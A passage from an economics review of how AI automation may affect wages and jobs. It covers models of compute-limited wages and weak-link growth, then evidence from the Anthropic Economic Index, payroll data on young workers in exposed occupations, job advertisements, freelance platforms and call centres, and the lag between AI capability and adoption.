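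The argument depends on server time being scarce. An hour of the person's work on complaints saves 20 minutes of server time, so the agency won't pay more for that hour than 20 minutes of server time costs. If the server costs $60 an hour, the person's wage can't exceed $20 an hour, and if the server's cost falls to $6 an hour, the limit falls to $2.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds a model of the whole economy on this limit. The model assumes that computing power grows without bound and that AI can eventually do all work, given enough of it. As AI grows, people no longer have the tasks at which they hold a comparative advantage to themselves. If the agency kept adding servers and used them all for quotes, it would soon have far more quotes than it could use and too few resolved complaints. It would therefore put some servers on complaints, and the person would work alongside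 AI for a wage tied to the price of computing.

In Restrepo's model, some work might stay entirely human because the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests possible examples such as hospitality, crafts and literature. But firms would automate this work if its pay exceeded the cost of the computing needed to do it.

### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

Comparative advantage therefore gives people something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee that they can live on the pay. If server time becomes cheap and abundant enough, pay of $20 an hour falls to $2 or 2 cents. Autor and Thompson treat it as a serious possibility that human labour will lose all scarcity value and most people will have nothing to sell.

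One reply is that a low dollar wage may still buy plenty. If AI also cuts food and housing prices by 90%, $2 buys as much of them as $20 did before. In Restrepo's model, the price of computing, measured in the goods it can produce, settles above zero, and so do real wages.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than before AI. In principle, they could set up a zone without AI and produce and earn what they did before. In a competitive economy they would leave the zone only for something better, so total wages must be at least as high as in the old economy, though some workers could still be worse off.

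The argument fails if people and AI need the same scarce resources. Farmers in the AI-free zone need land and energy, and data centre operators could outbid them for both. People's wages could then fall below the price of food even though they farm as well as ever. Restrepo concedes the point but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that total income from everything except computing would still rise, but that total includes income from land, so it could rise while workers who own no land become poorer.

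Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose those gains. In the O-ring example, the worker's extra hour is worth 9 without machines, up to 81 with two tasks automated, and nothing in that job once machines do all three.

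Thompson and colleagues also question whether computing can replace all human work. People watch sport partly to see humans struggle to win, so a faster robot is no substitute for a sprinter. Restrepo would reply that enough computing power can often make up for the lack of a human touch, as with a superb AI therapist that is always available. That seems more plausible for therapy than for sport, but it is hard to see how sport and performance could employ most people.

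A slow transition would at least postpone low wages. Thompson and colleagues cite a computer vision analysis estimating that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved each year. They also point to ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI score was then 16%, as a sign that matching people at some tasks might take enormous amounts of computing. That example is less convincing now that AI solves most of the test's puzzles, even on limited hardware.

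Restrepo's figures suggest that computing has a long way to grow before human labour becomes negligible. He estimates that the world's machines can perform about 10²¹ operations per second and one brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains would have between 80,000 and 8 million times the machines' capacity. The comparison is crude because AI may need far less computing than a brain to do paid work, in which case machines would dominate much sooner.

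### How the economy might respond as the set shrinks

If tasks are complements, economic growth should respond slowly to the first tasks lost and strongly to the last. Jones argues that growth speeds up substantially only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Wages follow a different path in Korinek and Suh's model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where total wages rise during early automation, peak, then fall while output keeps growing. Full automation doubles output in their main illustration and raises it elevenfold in another, where capital starts out ten times as plentiful as labour.

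The decline could be smooth or abrupt. Restrepo finds that if computing power is scarce, AI can do a task long before it is cheap enough to use, and workers move gradually to other tasks. The set of tasks humans do better then shrinks years before jobs change. If computing power is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and some workers' wages drop suddenly.

Past growth gives the indicator some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept doing only the tasks they did in 1950. Even with better machines, the tasks they didn't do would have limited output, so most growth came from machines taking over new tasks. The estimate concerns tasks that machines actually took over, and it is uncertain because the economists asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated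 in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

Their forecasts depend heavily on the assumed speed of automation. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate like the computer industry, incomes become infinite in the model around 2060. Growth in this fast case is 13% a year by 2040, but Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects at least 30%, because it predicts that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links.

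Economists also disagree about who would receive the income. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) argues from Gans and Goldfarb's model that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse, but in Restrepo's model it falls to zero. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital's share rises even when tasks are complements, because automation spreads to new tasks fast enough to outweigh the bottlenecks. Even if labour's share collapsed, a few workers might still do well. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), total labour income can shrink towards nothing while the average remaining job pays as much as before, because the number of jobs shrinks just as fast.

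Much of this disagreement is about whether some essential tasks will always need people. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, describes both outcomes in an earlier version of their model. If machines eventually do everything, labour's share of income goes to zero. If some essential tasks always need people, those tasks become so scarce relative to everything else that capital's share goes to zero. Either outcome is still possible after the set of tasks humans do better has shrunk by 99%.

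## What adoption and employment data show

In economists' models, the number of people in a job can stay the same for years after AI takes over the job's tasks. By late 2026 there were enough records of AI use, payrolls and job advertisements to start checking how long this delay is in practice. So far AI use is widespread but shallow. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, while total employment has hardly changed.

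### What people use Claude for

The Anthropic Economic Index tracks what people do with Claude over time. An automated classifier matches each sampled conversation to the O*NET task it most resembles. It also labels the conversation as work, coursework or personal, and as automation or augmentation. Automation means the user hands the task over, such as by telling Claude to translate a document. Augmentation means the user learns something, works through a draft with Claude or asks for comments.

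In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found over 3,000 tasks in conversations on its website, about a sixth of those on O*NET's list. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations. Slightly more than half were augmentation, but automation dominated where companies had connected Claude to their own software.

Anthropic introduced its measure of observed exposure in 2026 to turn such counts into a figure for each occupation. A task counts as covered if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as one a language model could speed up, and if people use Claude for it often enough at work. The occupation's score is

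Σ tᵢuᵢ

where tᵢ is the share of working time that task i takes, and uᵢ is 1 for automated use, 0.5 for augmentation and 0 for tasks without enough use. Suppose a travel agent spends 30% of the week computing costs, which the agency has automated with Claude, and 30% settling plans with customers, for which the agent asks Claude for suggestions. Another 30% goes on bookings, which Claude could speed up but doesn't touch. Observed exposure is then 30% + 15%, or 45%, although AI could speed up tasks that fill 90% of the week.

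Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry workers are at 67%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks, lifeguards and dishwashers, are in occupations with no observed exposure. Computing and mathematical occupations as a group have an observed exposure of 33%, compared with a theoretical exposure of 94% based on the 2023 ratings.

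The gap between 33% and 94% overstates the lag. Augmentation counts at half weight, so if all the recorded use in computing jobs were augmentation, people would be using Claude on tasks that fill 66% of the time. Anthropic also can't see what people do with ChatGPT or Gemini. The half weight can distort trends too, since observed exposure could double with no new tasks if users switched from working with Claude to handing work over to it.

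There are signs of such a switch. In the newest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) reports that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of conversation, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

Some of the 75% figure for programmers probably comes from people in other jobs who now write their own code. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 43.5% of ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific tasks concerned an occupation other than the user's.

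The June edition has no new coverage figures, but it includes estimates from about 9,700 Claude users of how much of their own work AI could do alone. These estimates were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. More than a third of the users expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The respondents are unusually keen users, and about 30% of them work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

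### Why use lags behind ability

Cost used to be a large part of the explanation. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) compared the wages firms pay for visual tasks, such as inspecting products, with the cost of building and running a computer vision system for each task. At the prices of the time, automation would have paid off for only the tasks that made up 23% of those wages. In one example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking food by eye. Automating the checks would save $14,400 a year, which is less than the system would cost.

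Much of that cost came from adapting a system to a single task. A general model can often do a new task from written instructions, and a coding agent can write some of the software that connects the model to a firm's files. The 23% figure is therefore out of date. It also doesn't apply directly to text work, which it never covered.

AI that often fails can cost more than its price per attempt suggests. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the average project was worth more than $580. But only 15.8% of its projects were acceptable, so each acceptable one could cost as much as $950. At the full budget, AI becomes cheaper than the professional once it succeeds on about 26% of projects, well before it succeeds as often as the professional. These figures exclude the cost of checking which projects are acceptable.

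The need to check AI output limits how much a company can gain from AI, even when it faces few other obstacles. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees have built tools to monitor the agents. The gains haven't disappeared, since Anthropic is producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson than before.

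Most organisations are at a much earlier stage of adoption. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), an annual review from Stanford University's AI institute, found that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but in nearly every business function, fewer than 10% used AI agents. An organisation can count towards the 88% by using AI in one department, so the figure is a poor measure of how many tasks AI does. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of surveyed Texas firms used AI in May 2026, up from 40% two years earlier.

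Moving from occasional use to agents usually means changing how people work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Reorganising takes longer than buying a subscription, and a firm has to do it again when a new model makes a different arrangement better.

Law and liability can hold back the use of AI even for technically simple tasks. Eloundou and colleagues rated "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" as fully exposed. Anthropic agrees that a language model could speed up the task, but has not seen people use Claude for it. The most obvious explanation is that someone has to be legally responsible for the prescription, but pharmacies may also use other software or have systems that don't connect to Claude. OpenAI's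 *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists human accountability, physical presence and customers' wish for human contact as reasons people may keep jobs whose tasks AI can do. Neither company estimates how much of the lag in adoption each cause explains.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence of an effect on employment comes from payroll records. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), an update to the Canaries project, uses data from ADP, which runs payroll for one in six American workers. The researchers followed the same 25,000 firms for five years, to April 2026, so that firms joining or leaving ADP could not affect the results. They ranked more than 730 occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and divided them into five groups. The table shows yearly employment growth since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

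| Workers | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| Aged 22 to 25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |

By April 2026, employment of young workers had risen by a total of about 7% in the least exposed occupations and fallen by about 12% in the most exposed. Employment fell among young software developers and customer service workers but grew among young home health aides. Young workers' employment also did worse in occupations where people mostly use Claude for automation, while how much they use it for augmentation made no clear difference.

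A fall of this size barely changes total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample in November 2022, and the most exposed occupations accounted for 38.3%. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, those in the most exposed group held about 2.8% of all jobs. Losing 12% of these would lower total employment by about 0.35%. This helps explain how the Budget Lab at Yale could find little relationship between AI exposure and total employment, even if the Canaries result is right.

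AI may not be the cause, though. US interest rates were rising quickly when ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing also discourages hiring. The Canaries researchers found the same pattern after adjusting for interest rates and remote work, and after leaving out technology companies. Stanford Digital Economy Lab also summarises several studies that bear on the cause:

- Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI.
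- Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed.
- Lambert and Schindler found that remote work can explain the decline in junior hiring in exposed jobs.
- Tucker found less hiring of young workers in exposed industries after ChatGPT, but part of the trend may have started earlier.

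The Danish result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI is responsible, because firms that encourage AI use should then have cut junior jobs more than other firms. It doesn't rule AI out, since staff can use AI without encouragement and a firm can stop hiring because it expects AI to improve. The effect of remote work is also hard to separate from that of AI exposure, because language models can often help with jobs that people can do on a laptop at home. The decline among young workers in exposed occupations is well documented, but it's unclear how much of it AI caused.

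Anthropic used the US government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment rates for the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and for workers with none. It found no significant change in the gap between the two groups since ChatGPT came out, and estimates that it could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, though this result is barely statistically significant. Many of those who weren't hired may have stayed at university or in another job, so they would not be counted as unemployed.

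Surveys of employed people miss anyone who lost a job and hasn't found another. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a poll of 1,250 employed adults in which about 3% had lost a job because of AI between 2023 and 2026, while 6% had moved into roles that AI created.

Economy-wide changes are also hard to find. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators of explosive growth driven by AI. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is capital's share of income, but it was rising long before language models, so its rise is weak evidence of AI's effect. Productivity growth showed no break from recent years.

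### AI agents and job advertisements

Job advertisements should react sooner than payrolls, because a firm can stop advertising long before its staff shrinks. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) linked 34.8 million American job advertisements to firms' exposure to AI agents, estimated from share prices.

1. OpenRouter, a service that gives its users access to more than 400 AI models, supplied weekly counts of agentic tokens. These are tokens in exchanges where the model ends its turn by calling a tool, for example to run code or edit a file.
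2. For each listed company, the researchers measured how closely its share price had followed growth in agentic tokens over the previous 26 weeks, after allowing for movements in the whole market.
3. They then compared later growth in job advertisements at companies with higher and lower exposure, adjusting for industry and company characteristics.

They also ran a test around the release of Claude Code 2.0 on September 29, 2025, using each company's exposure just before the release. The table shows how much lower growth in job advertisements was at companies with exposure one standard deviation higher.

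| Test | After six months | After nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 2.11% | 3.20% |
| From the release of Claude Code 2.0 | 4.73% | 4.33% |

Before the release, exposure was not significantly related to growth in job advertisements. Afterwards, the decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs (4.54% over six months), and the estimate for senior jobs was not statistically significant. Advertised wages did not fall. The Canaries data show the same pattern by seniority, which makes the result more credible because the two studies measure exposure in different ways.

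The timing is harder to explain. Growth in job advertisements was already lower in October 2025, when agents accounted for 10.3% of OpenRouter's tokens, up from 8.5% in September. Their share didn't reach half until March 2026. Firms may have cut hiring because they expected agents to do more, or the share-price measure may capture some other difference between companies. The largest effect in any industry was 7.5%, in health. That is surprising if agents were already replacing labour, since coding is among their most common uses.

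Borri and colleagues have some evidence that their measure captures agents. Companies with higher exposure were later more likely to mention AI agents in regulatory filings and earnings calls, but only by about 1.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. A company can also mention agents without using them.

### Freelancers and call centres

Freelance markets can react fastest, since a client who switches to AI doesn't have to lay anyone off. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million listings posted on a large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. After ChatGPT's release, listings for work that seemed easy to automate fell by 21% relative to listings for manual-intensive work. Listings for writing fell by 30%.

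More recent figures suggest that small, simple jobs have declined most. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. A count by the data firm Vollna found fewer new projects in 11 of Upwork's 12 main categories in 2025, with writing down 32% and translation down 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. That left about 13% fewer entry-level projects than if they had fallen at the market's rate. AI may also have caused some of the overall fall, but a weak economy or clients moving to other platforms could explain it too.

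OpenAI and Upwork's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), which shares its title with Chin and Richmond's July report, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows and that projects involving AI have larger budgets. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that, after adjusting for the type of work and the month of posting, fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects and recorded hours about 41% higher, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. These figures compare different projects, so they don't show that adding AI to a project makes it bigger, or that freelancers who lost small jobs got the large ones.

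Call centres are the clearest case of a line of work starting to shrink. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

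The decline is not universal. The Philippine industry association says its contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026). One possible reason is that companies in rich countries are still moving work to cheaper countries while AI reduces the total amount of work.

### Whether test results predict adoption and job loss

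Nobody has yet tracked a large set of tasks from test results with known dates, through adoption, to employment. The nearest substitute is to check how well exposure ratings from 2023 predicted what came later.

GPT-4's exposure ratings did well at identifying work that people wouldn't use AI for. The tasks rated as having no exposure make up roughly half of O*NET's tasks but only 3% of Claude use. Among the exposed tasks, however, Mouchel and colleagues found that the ratings were a poor guide to where people now use Claude.

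The ratings have a mixed record on employment. In the Canaries data, they separate occupations where employment of workers aged 22 to 25 is growing from those where it is shrinking. But Borri and colleagues found that occupational exposure scores, including Webb's and those of Eloundou and colleagues, had limited power to predict changes in companies' job advertisements. These findings can both be true because a company's advertisements cover many occupations and levels of seniority, which can hide a change confined to junior workers in a few occupations.

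An earlier forecast about offshoring failed in a similar way. According to Anthropic, a prominent study classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, yet most of those jobs had healthy employment growth over the following decade. The study may have correctly identified work that companies could move abroad without predicting whether they would move it.

The delays also vary widely. The table counts each one from an early sign that AI could help with the work, because no test compared AI with the people doing it at the time.

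| Work | Early sign | Later record | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writing | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Listings down 30% by July 2023 | Under 8 months |
| Call centres | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Employment peaked in December 2023 | About 1 year |
| Software | Simple algorithms in readable code, 2021 | Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 down nearly 20% from 2024 | 3 to 5 years |
| Authorising drug refills | Rated fully exposed, 2023 | No observed use of Claude by 2026 | About 3 years so far |

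These delays are rough estimates, and AI may not have caused all of the changes. The delays also depend on the starting point chosen. Measuring from ChatGPT's release instead of the first working code would shorten the delay for software by at most two years. Even so, a forecaster who knew only that AI could help with all four kinds of work would have had little reason to expect a delay of months in one case and years in another.

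How each kind of work is organised helps explain the differences. Programmers can test code by running it, and they usually don't need permission to try a new tool. A company can let a chatbot answer simple questions and pass the difficult ones to a person. In medicine, however, a wrong prescription can injure someone before anybody notices, and the person who authorised it may lose their licence. Law has a similar gap between test performance and use. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023, but Anthropic still lists representing clients in court among the tasks AI cannot do.

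Staff turnover probably also affects how fast a workforce shrinks. People at the 58 companies in Anthropic's interviews described few layoffs but less hiring, and a company that shrinks this way can do so only as fast as people leave. A call centre where 30 of 100 workers leave each year can shrink by 30% in a year without dismissing anyone. An office where five in 100 leave can shrink by only 5% without layoffs, even if AI is equally good at the work.

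Employers' predictions aren't a reliable guide to the delay either. In Stanford HAI's report, a third of organisations expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, and in nearly every business function, expected cuts exceeded those already made. The organisations may be about to make those cuts, or may be underestimating how long reorganisation takes.

Test scores and adoption did rise together in one case. Between September 2025 and February 2026, AI went from just below professionals to level with them on GDPval, and agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 8.5% to 44.8%. Better models probably drove both. But the token share overstates how common agents had become. In a later sample, an agent request used about five times as many tokens as a request that involved neither agents nor coding. At that ratio, 44.8% of tokens would be only about 14% of requests. OpenRouter's users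 also pay for direct access to AI models, so they are likely to adopt agents earlier than most firms.

Forecasts that expect AI to affect jobs when it matches human performance can be too late as well as too early. Stanford HAI reports that AI raises productivity in customer support by 14% to 15%, though it is far from replacing the worker. Listings for freelance writing had fallen by 30% by July 2023, yet GPT-4o, released the following year, produced better work than professionals on only 12.5% of GDPval's tasks. Many clients evidently didn't need work as good as a professional's, or preferred a weaker draft that cost almost nothing and arrived within a minute.
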